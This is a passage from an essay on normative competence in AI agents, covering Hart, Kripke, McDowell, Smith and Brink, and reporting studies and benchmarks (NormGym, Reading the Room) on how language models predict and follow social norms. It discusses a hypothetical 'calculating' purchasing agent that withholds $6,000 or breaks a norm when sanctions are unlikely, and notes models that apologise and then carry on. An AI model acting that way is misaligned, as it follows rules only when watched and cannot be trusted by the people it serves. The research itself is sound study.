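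Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023) did not specify the content of the norms. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, each agent could see every sanction in the group, and a classifier in its program learned from these sanctions which behaviour the group approved or disapproved of. Norms emerged without a court or any other central authority, and under some conditions they helped the group cooperate.

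These agents are largely predictors, since they learn the group's classification from the sanctions they see. But the researchers also gave them a motivation to punish in accord with the group. This motivation resembles the wish to do as others do, which Hart included among the motives for accepting a rule, though it concerns only how an agent treats others. Neither experiment shows that agents with no built-in interest in punishing would develop one. In the boycott model, agents do have a selfish reason to punish, but the classification comes from outside.

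### Who decides the next case

Suppose the seller switches to cheaper packaging that lets in rain, and no one has ruled on this before. The buyers and the seller try to predict how the classification institution, here a single arbitrator, will rule. She could try to predict which deliveries the buyers will boycott. But the buyers will boycott whatever they expect her to call wrongful, so she would be predicting their predictions of her. Whichever verdict everyone expects, "wrongful" or "not wrongful", will prove correct, so prediction alone doesn't tell her which to announce.

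If she tossed a coin, both buyers would know what to do about this delivery, but they couldn't predict her later rulings from earlier tosses, and the model requires that they can. She needs to decide by a standard that also applies to other cases, such as whether the goods arrived in usable condition.

The arbitrator's motive for applying the standard could be selfish. Perhaps traders pay her a fee and would go elsewhere if her rulings became erratic. If she therefore makes it her policy to apply the standard, and regards any departure from it by herself or another arbitrator as a mistake, she accepts it in Hart's undemanding sense. If she instead asks each time what would benefit her most, the seller could bribe her. A wrongful delivery that brings no boycott saves the seller 55, so it could offer her up to 55 for a favourable ruling. As the buyers found this out, they would have less and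 less reason to rely on her.

Hadfield and Weingast avoid the problem by requiring that the people who classify have no stake in the result. They do not model what these people want, and they leave how such institutions arise to later work. They therefore explain why buyers are willing to punish, but assume that the arbitrator is loyal to the standard.

The model mostly moves acceptance from the buyers and sellers to the institution. Buyers and sellers need not accept the rules, even though they carry out all the punishment, but the institution must include people who treat its standards as a guide to their own rulings, or people whom someone else reliably makes follow those standards. This is close to Hart's division between officials and citizens. The model's main advance on Hart is to show that citizens who accept none of the rules can both obey the law and enforce it.

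The same limit applies to the AI model that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell would let agents consult in place of a human jury. The model can predict what a jury would say because some of the cases are still decided by real juries, which have to make up their own minds.

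## Whether someone who does not share a norm can classify new cases

Jurors decide a case by asking what the standard requires. A model that predicts their verdicts has only the verdicts of earlier juries as evidence. More than one rule always fits that record, and those rules can imply different verdicts in a new case. Some philosophers think that only someone who shares the outlook behind a norm can tell how it applies to such a case. If they are right, an agent would have to take on a community's outlook before it could reliably predict its verdicts, so the two criteria of normative competence would be less distinct than they seem.

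### One record, many rules

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's example to language models. A woman has never added a number as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which he defines like this:

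x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. She can't refute the sceptic with her past sums, since they fit both meanings. Stating the rule for addition doesn't help either, because he can give its words a strange reading. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains, Wittgenstein saw that if following a rule were only interpreting it, any action could count as following it.

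The distance people keep in conversation is a social example. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call it an implicit norm, one that people can't put into agreed words although they agree about particular cases. Imagine a newcomer who has watched hundreds of conversations between strangers, all in quiet rooms and all at about an arm's length. Now she has to speak to a stranger beside a loud machine in a factory. Her observations fit the rule "stand an arm's length apart" and the rule "stand an arm's length apart in quiet rooms, and close enough to be heard elsewhere" equally well. Most people would step closer without thinking because they know why the distance matters to people, but the newcomer can't tell from her observations that she should.

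Her problem is that she doesn't know which of these rules people are following. Kripke's sceptic raises a deeper problem by asking what could make it true that they have been following one and not the other. Kripke replies that no fact about a single person makes it true, and that an answer is correct if it survives the community's practice of correcting its members.

A forecaster does not need to answer the sceptic, because the aim is only to predict the verdict the community will actually give. If the newcomer expects the factory worker to find an arm's length absurd, and he does, she was right. But she still has to extend the rule to new cases as he would, and success with old cases is weak evidence that she can. Barman and colleagues found that models trained to add numbers up to a certain length were nearly always right within that length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers,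 although the rule was the same. They also point out that other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model in a test is checked only against "a frozen record of judgments".

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes the stricter view that producing the right outputs counts as following a rule only if others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. A purchasing agent that learns from its suppliers' complaints can at least be corrected.

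### McDowell's argument

John McDowell used the rule-following problem in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) to attack a theory about value. Non-cognitivists hold that a value judgement expresses an attitude, not a belief about how things are. Words such as "cruel", "rude" and "courageous" are awkward for them, because these words seem to describe and evaluate at the same time. Philosophers say that they express *thick concepts*. The usual non-cognitivist explanation is that such a word has two parts, a description that settles which acts it covers and an attitude towards those acts. McDowell argued that the two often can't be separated. His argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out for the word "chaste", runs as follows for "cruel":

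1. If "cruel" consists of a description and an attitude, the description alone settles which acts are cruel.
2. An outsider could then learn which acts the word covers, and apply it to new ones, without any grasp of why the people who use it care about cruelty.
3. But an outsider with no grasp of that could not apply it to new cases.
4. So "cruel" does not consist of a description and an attitude.

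The third premise usually rests on the claim that the acts such a word describes have nothing in common except what someone with the evaluative outlook can see in them. Philosophers call this *shapelessness*. For example, a surgeon may cause terrible pain without being cruel, and a host who smiles all evening may be cruel if she has seated a woman next to the husband who has just left her. An outsider who had learned to treat pain or raised voices as the signs of cruelty would get both cases wrong.

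In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom (2010) considers describing courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps crying babies in a hospital until they are quiet, because he wants to read there, fits this description, but nobody would call him courageous. We could add that a courageous act must not be too foolish or degrading, but deciding how foolish is too foolish requires an evaluation. Croom concludes that mastering such words takes "a moral upbringing".

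One objection is that if cruel acts share no feature an outsider could detect, insiders may not be applying a word consistently at all, and may only be reacting to one thing after another. McDowell replies by drawing on Wittgenstein. Even with "plus", we all go on alike because we share a sense of what the natural next step is, and nothing outside human practice guarantees that we will. This conflicts with how we like to think of learning a word's meaning, which McDowell's *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984) describes as a kind of contract that obliges us to go on in a particular way. If dependence on shared responses is good enough for arithmetic, McDowell thinks, it can't show that talk of cruelty is a sham.

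R. M. Hare, a leading non-cognitivist, rejected the premise about outsiders. He thought an outsider could learn to predict when people would say "chaste" by noticing how new cases resemble old ones. She could do this using a purely descriptive word of her own that covers the same acts. McDowell's followers reply that the relevant resemblances are evaluative, so she wouldn't notice them.

Whether someone who does not share a norm can classify new cases may depend on the word. Gibbard imagined a tribe, the Kumi, who glory in killing outsiders in the face of danger and call such acts *gopa*. A visitor could predict their use of the word quite well without finding the killings glorious. An outsider can also identify a "late payment" by checking it against the date on the invoice. "Rude" is harder to apply. Philippa Foot suggested that an act is rude if it causes offence by indicating a lack of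 respect, but an outsider who knows this must still find out what the locals regard as a lack of respect.

### Williams and Blackburn

Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), supported McDowell's argument. He thought an anthropologist who wants to predict what people will call chaste must "grasp imaginatively" why they care about chastity, but does not have to care about it herself. In his view, a sympathetic observer could follow a society's use of a concept, predict it and even join in discussions about it without adopting the concept herself, as anthropologists do with witchcraft.

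In *Rule-Following and Moral Realism* (1981), a reply published in the same volume as McDowell's article, Simon Blackburn granted that outsiders might fail but did not accept that this refutes non-cognitivism. His example was humour. Nobody can write down what all funny things have in common, and a person without our sense of humour would be bad at predicting when we will laugh. We should expect this if "funny" marks a shared reaction, because human reactions are complicated and we understand our own poorly. The outsider's failure therefore gives us no reason to think that the rest of us perceive a special property of funniness.

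The philosophers Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka later showed how a non-cognitivist could build this into the meaning of a word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they take "just" to mean roughly that a distribution is good because of certain unspecified features. The outsider can't identify these features without making evaluative judgements. On this account, "just" still has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, but the descriptive part alone doesn't settle which distributions are just, so the first premise of McDowell's argument fails.

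This is a serious reply for the theory of value, but it changes little for the classification criterion because it does not remove the outsider's difficulty. A developer whose agent can't tell what people will find cruel has the same problem whether cruelty is a property or a projection of people's reactions. Blackburn's example does suggest what the agent might be missing, though. A comedian who has told the same jokes for thirty years and no longer finds any of them funny can still tell which new joke will get a laugh. He needs access to the reaction, but he doesn't need to have it when he makes the judgment.

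### Understanding, imagining and accepting

"Sharing the outlook" can mean understanding it, imagining it or accepting it. A strict religious community, for example, may classify some clothes as immodest. A historian who understands the outlook can explain what modesty means to the members and what they fear would happen without it. A novelist who imagines it can look at a new coat as a member would. A member who accepts the standard dresses by it and criticises people who don't.

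A woman who left the community at thirty no longer accepts its standard of dress, but she may still recognize immediately that her mother would object to a new style of sleeve. If classifying new cases required acceptance, she would have lost this ability when she stopped accepting the standard. She may well lose it gradually because she no longer hears the community's arguments, but a devout member who moved abroad would lose it for the same reason.

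McDowell's wording doesn't require acceptance either. In the passage that Croom quotes, he complains that the non-cognitivist's outsider could master a word "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". Someone can make sense of other people's admiration without sharing it. Blackburn's example shows why explicit understanding may not be enough. A scholar with an excellent theory of humour might predict laughter worse than the tired comedian does, because the theory leaves out most of what people respond to. So the argument supports requiring understanding and, where insiders can't say what guides them, something like imagination, but not acceptance.

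McDowell's argument does apply to Hart's observer at the traffic light, who records only what the drivers do. He might predict their behavior at red and green lights for years and still have no idea what they will think of a driver who goes through a red light to make way for an ambulance. Hart's anthropologist, who understands how members regard their rules, is in a much better position. So is an imaginative confidence trickster, who has to know what his victims will find generous or trustworthy, even in situations they have never met before. A follower of Hart therefore can't use McDowell's argument to show that reliable forecasters will be people who accept the rules.

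### A blind person's colour words

Someone could still object that a person who classifies reliably but doesn't care hasn't really mastered the word "wrong". The philosopher Michael Smith discusses this possibility in *The Moral Problem* (1994) by comparing moral words with colour words. He imagines a woman, blind from birth, with a machine that lets her feel the properties of surfaces through her skin. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone else. Some philosophers would say she has mastered the colour words, while others would say mastery requires being able to have the right visual experiences. Smith argues that her reliability can't settle the question, since both sides already agree that she is reliable.

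He thinks the same is true of someone who sorts acts correctly into right and wrong but is never motivated by the result. On his view, a person who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it unless she is irrational, for instance through weakness of will, so a perfectly rational person who felt no motivation would be using moral words without making moral judgements.

David Brink takes the opposite view in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). His *amoralist* recognises what morality demands and remains unmoved. Brink thinks we can easily conceive of such a person, and that we must be able to if we are to make sense of a traditional kind of sceptic, who admits that there are moral facts but asks why he should care about them. Hare had suggested that people like this use "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean only what others call wrong. Brink answers that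 the amoralist can also mean that something really is wrong. She may believe that eating meat is wrong, whatever the people around her think, and still eat it.

Michael Smith also has a positive argument that judgement brings motivation with it. Suppose a good person intends to vote for one party, and a friend persuades her that it would be right to vote for the other. Her motivation will normally change with her judgement, which is easy to explain if he is right. Brink has to explain the change by saying that good people have a standing desire to do whatever is right. Michael Smith calls such a desire a fetish, because good people care directly about things like honesty and the welfare of their friends.

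The constrained purchasing agent has a standing aim of this sort, since it avoids whatever is labelled "wrongful". The objection seems weaker for conventional norms. Nobody thinks worse of a man who takes off his hat in church only because that is the rule there.

An agent can forecast a community's verdicts even if it uses "wrong" only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to mean what the community calls wrong. The calculating agent knew that the community called withholding the $6,000 wrongful, and its forecast was correct whether or not the agent itself judged that withholding the money was wrong. Michael Smith's view implies that it never made that judgment, while Brink's allows that it may have.

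But the blind woman's machine may also be unreliable in practice. Surfaces with different physical properties can look the same shade of red to human eyes, so somebody must have calibrated the machine against the reports of sighted people. If it works by sensing how surfaces reflect light, it would identify a phone screen showing a red square as a dark piece of glass, while a sighted child would say "red".

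### How well language models predict familiar norms

Language models are in some ways like the blind woman. They have never attended a church service or a job interview, and have learned about both mainly from what people wrote. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well the models predict what Americans find appropriate.

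The researchers combined 37 kinds of behaviour, such as belching, flirting and doing a jigsaw puzzle, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a football game, to make 555 scenarios. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving each scenario about 40 ratings. The models estimated each scenario's average rating five times. The table shows how far each model's estimates were from the true averages, and how many of the 555 people had given ratings that were further from them.

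| Model | Average error, in points | People further from the average | Same, with the model's estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favors the models, because they estimated the average rating while the people gave their own. Someone who enjoys singing on buses might rate it 8 while knowing that most passengers would disagree. Strimling and colleagues reply that people giving such ratings are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be. A 2026 follow-up from the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed the difference in tasks by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. Six models were still clearly more accurate than the average person.

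The follow-up also found that people make different mistakes from one another, so averaging their estimates largely cancels out their errors. Averaging the models' estimates helps little because the models tend to make the same mistakes. The best estimates came from combining people and models. If many firms ran their purchasing on a few similar models, the agents might all misjudge the same case, and checking one agent against another would not reveal the mistake.

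Some of the shared errors look like those of McDowell's outsider. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymn books and scripture. It rated mumbling at the movies at 1.27, while people rated it at 4.00. People generally disapprove of mumbling, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to say something. All four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and Strimling and colleagues suspect that this error came from films and novels. In each case, a model seems to have judged a behaviour by its general reputation and missed its meaning in that setting.

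These limits are not fixed, however. GPT-4.5's worst error was rating waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, which people rated 7.72. The other three models came within about a point of the human rating. GPT-5 rated reading in church too high rather than too low.

### Other societies and other people's reactions

Language models predict norms within a society much better than they predict differences between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. Within a society, the models' estimates followed people's ratings closely, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But the models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the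 ratings in the survey. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given act, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33.

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more openly about cultural differences in what is vulgar than about differences in where it is acceptable to talk. None of the models identified how Algeria and Saudi Arabia differ, even when the researchers asked in Arabic.

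The survey relied on convenience samples, mostly of students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates. When the researchers asked how norms had shifted over twenty years, three of the four models got the direction right less often than they would have by always guessing that people had become more permissive. All four models are older than today's best, which may do better.

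Predicting sanctions is a separate skill. According to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), language models overpredict gossip and confrontation after someone breaks a norm, whereas people mostly prefer to do nothing. An agent that made the same error and cared only about sanctions would follow norms more closely than the actual risk of sanctions justified.

### What the models do to McDowell's premise

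McDowell assumed that an outsider who does not understand why people care about a norm could not apply it to new cases. The models' results with American norms look like a counterexample. They certainly count against Croom's requirement of a moral upbringing, at least for judgements of what is appropriate. These may be easier to predict than judgements of what is cruel.

McDowell's defenders could say that the cases weren't new, since people have written a great deal about how to behave at job interviews. That can't be the whole explanation, because none of GPT-4.5's ten worst errors involved a jigsaw puzzle, and probably few people have ever discussed doing one at a football game. Still, jigsaw puzzles and football games are each familiar, and the model only had to combine them.

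A better defence is that the models differ from McDowell's outsider, who gets descriptions of acts and has to find the pattern in them. The models learned from insiders' complaints, apologies, advice columns and jokes, which are full of evaluations and reasons for them. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites researchers who describe a language model as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". If that is right, the models acquired the insiders' outlook from the text, much as the blind woman's machine relied on sighted people's vision for its calibration. To test the premise directly, researchers would have to train a model on text stripped of every evaluative word and every reaction, and then ask it what is rude.

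This somewhat weakens the shapelessness thesis. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that if right acts had nothing in common, nobody could learn the word "right" from limited examples. McDowell's side could answer that children learn it because they already share our reactions. A language model doesn't start with human reactions, so its success is better evidence than a child's that there is a pattern to learn. But the pattern may lie in how people respond to acts and write about them, rather than in anything a description of the acts alone would reveal.

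The results don't support the idea that prediction requires acceptance. One model estimated the norms of 90 societies, and it can't have accepted all of them as standards for its own conduct, since they conflict. It may have extended a single outlook to all 90, which would explain why it made them look so alike. There is some evidence for this, since three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States when Eriksson and colleagues named no society, and UMass Amherst (2026) reports that the older GPT-4o was more accurate about the moral concerns of Western nations. But the models may instead have had too little information about the other societies, which fits well with their better results for kissing and flirting, since people write about these more openly. Norms that researchers invent make it easier to separate what a model works out from what it has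 read, because no insider has written about them.

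## What tests of language models measure

Two studies from late 2026 tested language models on invented norms. In NormGym (Li and colleagues, November), a newcomer walks around a simulated café or shop. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn and colleagues, October), a newcomer tries to join a debate. Both are meant to measure whether a model can work out what a community punishes and adjust to it, but their scores partly reflect other abilities.

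### Fifty norms in a simulated café

A NormGym community consists of six to ten agents who move around a grid to order, sit down and leave. One of 50 hidden norms applies to all of them. One norm bans use of the left door, and another allows movement only on even-numbered turns. Others require a queue that zigzags away from the counter, or give each of three shirt-colour groups its own exit. Simple scripts control everyone except the newcomer. During the learning phase, at least one scripted agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see someone get a red X for breaking it.

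The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and writes down its best guess as it goes. It then acts on its final guess in new rounds, some in the same café and some in a place it has never seen. Li and colleagues arranged these rounds so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A round counts as a *joint success* only if the newcomer reaches both its goals, such as ordering and then leaving, without breaking the norm.

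| Newcomer | Goals reached, café | Joint success, café | Joint success, new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The models' main difficulty was finding the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the norm. For the human figure, fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. Li and colleagues report only the best result because they wanted to check that people can solve the tasks at all. The figure therefore doesn't show whether a typical person would do better than Opus 5.

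Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, but nobody seems to have published results for them on either test. The scores may therefore understate what the best models of December 2026 can do.

### What joint success counts

Someone who classifies conduct accurately doesn't mistake permitted acts for forbidden ones. This mistake hardly lowers joint success, because a newcomer can avoid many harmless acts and still reach its goals. When Li and colleagues split the models' final guesses into separate rules, 43 percent of Opus 5's rules had no basis in the real norm, and another 29 percent only repeated the instructions. In one café where the queue had to bend left, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but also invented an exit route and several areas to keep out of. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules and got a larger share of them at least partly right, yet Opus 5 had more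 joint successes.

The test also gives the newcomer the bad man's incentives. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step and 20 for each violation. If it reaches both goals in 30 steps, it scores 17 without a violation and -3 with one. The red X follows every violation, so breaking the norm never benefits the newcomer. The instructions for the final rounds also tell it to comply with the norm it has learned.

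This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model has learned a norm, because a model that has learned it gains nothing by breaking it. But the calculating purchasing agent, which withheld the $6,000 because a complaint was unlikely, would also gain nothing, so it could get a perfect score. Suppose instead that only one violation in ten brought a penalty, and that the permitted door was 30 steps further away than the forbidden one. The calculating agent would use the forbidden door, because it would lose an expected 2 points there and 3 points on the detour. An agent that accepted the norm would still walk the extra 30 steps.

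Penalties can also teach an agent to wait instead of pursuing its goals. Li and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch, a separate one for each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one type of network reached all its goals in the café, with joint success in 6.7 percent of rounds. With the penalties, it spent more than half its steps waiting and reached only 10.7 percent of its goals, with joint success in 8.0 percent of rounds. Counting only violations could have made a newcomer that never moved look very competent.

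### 173 moves that nobody punished

The language models learned little from watching others. Their guesses improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. In one round, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it observed other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it revised its guess only after receiving a penalty itself.

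A purchasing agent that learned this way would have to pay its own suppliers late to find out whether they minded, even if it could see how they treated other retailers. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

The design of the test may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues gave each model notes on its last ten steps and on up to five earlier occasions when it had received a penalty. The notes included the other agents' positions but not their penalties, which appeared only as red crosses in the current picture, so the models had a better record of their own violations than of anyone else's. But the 173 moves that contradicted GPT-5.6 Sol's belief occurred over 56 steps, so the last ten steps would usually have included about 30 of them, which should have been enough for it to reject the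 belief.

### Training a model to judge others

If prediction is the core of normative competence, a model that gets better at classifying conduct might also behave better. To check this, Li and colleagues trained versions of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested them in the café on the other 17.

| What the model practised | Joint success | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 23.5% |
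| Picking the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing a permitted and efficient move | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Both choosing and judging | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The practice in judging raised the model's accuracy on norms it had not practised from 53.4 percent, little better than guessing, to 79.9 percent. But its conduct in the café did not improve. An agent can evidently become much better at classifying other agents' moves without becoming better at following a norm it has to discover.

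However, the comparison is unfair to the model that only practised judging. Before the other models practised choosing moves, Li and colleagues trained them on examples of successful rounds. The judging model had no such preparation, and it reached no more of its goals than the untrained model did. An agent that can't find its way to the counter and out again can't achieve a joint success, however well it judges.

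A fairer comparison is between the model that practised only choosing and the one that practised both choosing and judging, since they had the same preparation. The second model had seven joint successes in 51 rounds and the first had one, even though the second had only half as much practice in choosing. Practice in judging seems to have helped, but there were too few successes to be sure. The result suggests that classification helps an agent that is also learning how to act. This is compatible with the classification criterion, which requires an agent to adjust its behaviour as well as predict verdicts. It gives little support to the idea that developers could train a good classifier and expect good conduct to follow.

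The practice also did not teach the models to learn from others. Even the best model's guesses barely changed after it was shown other agents complying or being penalized.

### Getting into the debate

In Wynn and colleagues' test, a newcomer gets help with exam questions only if its messages follow a hidden norm. The test has 48 such norms, including using a star emoji, ending messages with the made-up word "klomble" and writing "true" exactly twice. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches the other agents at first and then takes part more and more often.

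Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even when the newcomer was Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model than the one usually used. Its instructions didn't mention a norm and said only that if other agents were unwilling to talk, it should find constructive ways to restart the discussion. It therefore had to realise by itself that "No response." was a punishment, whereas NormGym's instructions tell the newcomer to look for a norm. People who join a new group often have to realise this too, so the failure is important, but the newcomer may have failed to suspect that there was a norm rather than failed to identify it.

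The researchers then added a *normative module*, a second model that edits the newcomer's messages before it sends them. (Sarkar and colleagues used the same name for a component that works out which authority a group follows.) They tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* reads transcripts of the other agents' conversations and makes the newcomer's message consistent with them.
- *Infer + Edit* reads such transcripts, states the norm in a sentence or two, and then edits the message to comply with it.
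- *Contrastive* compares the other agents' messages with messages from the newcomer that they refused to answer.
- *Theory of Mind* also compares the two, and keeps notes on what it believes the norm is and what each of the other agents seems to believe.

Direct Edit did best, with the newcomer's messages following the norm about 61 percent of the time. Results for Infer + Edit ranged from 6 percent when Qwen3 8B ran the module to 63 percent when Gemma 4 31B did.

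The most successful design therefore never has to state a norm or predict a verdict. Similarly, a guest at a formal dinner who copies how the others use their forks may offend no one, but he couldn't say which mistakes would have caused offence. The score measures how often the newcomer conforms, and a newcomer can conform by mimicry without classifying anything.

Some of the newcomer's failures also had little to do with understanding norms. Its messages followed about 61 percent of norms that required a simple insertion, such as a symbol, but only 17 percent of norms that required an exact count. A model may correctly infer that it has to write "true" exactly twice and still write it three times. Telling the newcomer the norm, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Sol, would show how many failures are of this kind.

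### Copying what nobody enforces

In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. One community required a lightning-bolt emoji, and its members also had a habit of using a star, the word "side" or the made-up word "velmish". A module treated all four as required in every message and assigned functions to some of them, such as lightning bolts for paragraphs and stars for secondary points. The models that followed the norm best generally also copied the most habits. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind designs, which take the unanswered messages into account, copied somewhat less.

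Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions *over-imitation*. Wynn and colleagues conclude from this copying that the models imitate behaviour without inferring what the community enforces. That conclusion is too strong for Direct Edit, which copied the habits because its instructions were to make messages consistent with the transcripts.

Copying was also safe. The other agents answered a message with all four features the same way as one with only the lightning bolt, so a newcomer that copied everything got the help it wanted. To find out which feature mattered, it would have had to leave one out and risk getting no answer, and it had no reason to do that.

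The researchers therefore made copying habits use up words the newcomer needed for the task. They limited its messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. The newcomer and the modules were told about the limit. A sonnet takes up more than 100 words, so a newcomer that distinguished habits from norms should have left it out. In nearly every version, the newcomer gave fewer correct answers and followed the norm less often. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the most successful model, both measures fell by more than half whichever module it ran.

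This is better evidence for Wynn and colleagues' conclusion, because copying now interfered with the newcomer's own goal. It is most convincing for the three designs that try to identify the norm, because Direct Edit still had an instruction to match the transcripts and had to balance it against the word limit.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to copy less

Li and colleagues ran their own imitation check. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored perfectly on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each banned a particular door. In one case, it took the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way to each other.

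GPT-5.6 Sol is probably better at this than the smaller models that ran Wynn and colleagues' modules, and the check used only norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered. The feedback was also clearer, because a red X marks one agent for one move, while "No response." rejects a whole message, which may differ from an acceptable one in many ways.

Wynn and colleagues count every habit the newcomer copies, while Li and colleagues count joint successes, which copying doesn't necessarily reduce. If the norm concerned how agents move, GPT-5.6 Sol could have left by the same door as everyone else and still passed. The spurious rules in the models' guesses suggest that strong models also infer norms that don't exist. To settle the question, researchers would have to run the same model in both tests and count the copied habits in each.

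### Children who correct a puppet

Wynn and colleagues contrast their models with children, who also over-imitate but do so more selectively. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Rationality of (Over)imitation*, describe a typical experiment. An adult taps a box with a stick, which achieves nothing, and then opens its door and takes out a reward. From the age of about two or three, many children tap the box too. They do so more often if the adult said "This is how daxing is done" than if the adult only talked about opening the box. They also copy the unnecessary action more when others are watching, and less when it would destroy another person's valuable property.

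Children are not always so attentive to what a group approves of. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, showed three-year-olds videos of four adults who opened a puzzle box by a slow method and a fifth who used a quicker one. The four adults praised the fifth, criticised her or did not react. Each child then tried three such boxes. On average, children tried the slow method first on 2.9 boxes after seeing the fifth adult praised and on 2.8 after seeing her criticised. With only 11 children in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of approval, but these children clearly paid more attention to what most of the adults did than to what they approved of.

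Psychologists also disagree about why children over-imitate. Children may want to follow norms and connect with the person they copy, or they may copy intentional actions without asking what each step is for (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021, *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*). If the second is right, children who over-imitate are doing something like Direct Edit.

The difference is clearer in how children treat others. In many of these experiments, a puppet then opens the box without tapping it first. Keupp and colleagues report that children often object unprompted, for instance by saying "You have to knock!" They do this when they think tapping is part of the activity, but not when they think the point is just to get the reward. They object less when tapping would do damage. The puppet's omission doesn't harm the children, yet they hold the puppet to the same standard as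 themselves, which is one of Hart's signs that a person accepts a rule.

Neither test of language models looks for this sign. NormGym's newcomer can only move or wait, so it cannot object to anything. The newcomer in the debate could criticise the others, but Wynn and colleagues score only whether its own messages follow the norm. The small model's practice at judging other agents' moves did not test for this sign either, because the model was rewarded for the correct label whether or not it held the other agent to the norm.

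Researchers could also remove the means by which agents reward and punish one another and see whether a pattern of behaviour persists, as Anagnou and Salge (2026) suggest in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. They point out that most experiments give the models a goal, such as earning points, and so can't show what the models would treat as important without one. They contrast such experiments with the case of a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" but also tries to help the supplier's agent, where nobody has assigned points to either aim.

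In NormGym, researchers could tell the newcomer that penalties have ended and drop the instruction to comply. A newcomer that was only maximising points would then take the shortest route. One that still followed the norm might accept it, but it might also have a built-in constraint or be repeating a habit from training. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that different social processes can produce similar behaviour in groups of language models.

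In both tests, every violation leaves the newcomer worse off and its view of other agents' conduct doesn't affect the result, so the calculating, constrained and accepting purchasing agents could all get the same score. Asking the newcomer to comment on other agents' violations would help to separate them, but the answers would need checking. Anagnou and Salge warn that a model may apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before. A model could also say "You have to use the other door" only because people say such things in the text it learned from. Its criticism would be better evidence of acceptance if it applied the same standard to its own conduct when it expected no penalty.

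## Judging conduct correctly and acting otherwise

An agent could tell others to use the permitted door and then go through the forbidden one itself. Philosophers of moral responsibility have long discussed people who behave like this, and they used the term "normative competence" before AI researchers did. In their sense, it includes both the ability to recognise what is wrong and the ability to act accordingly.

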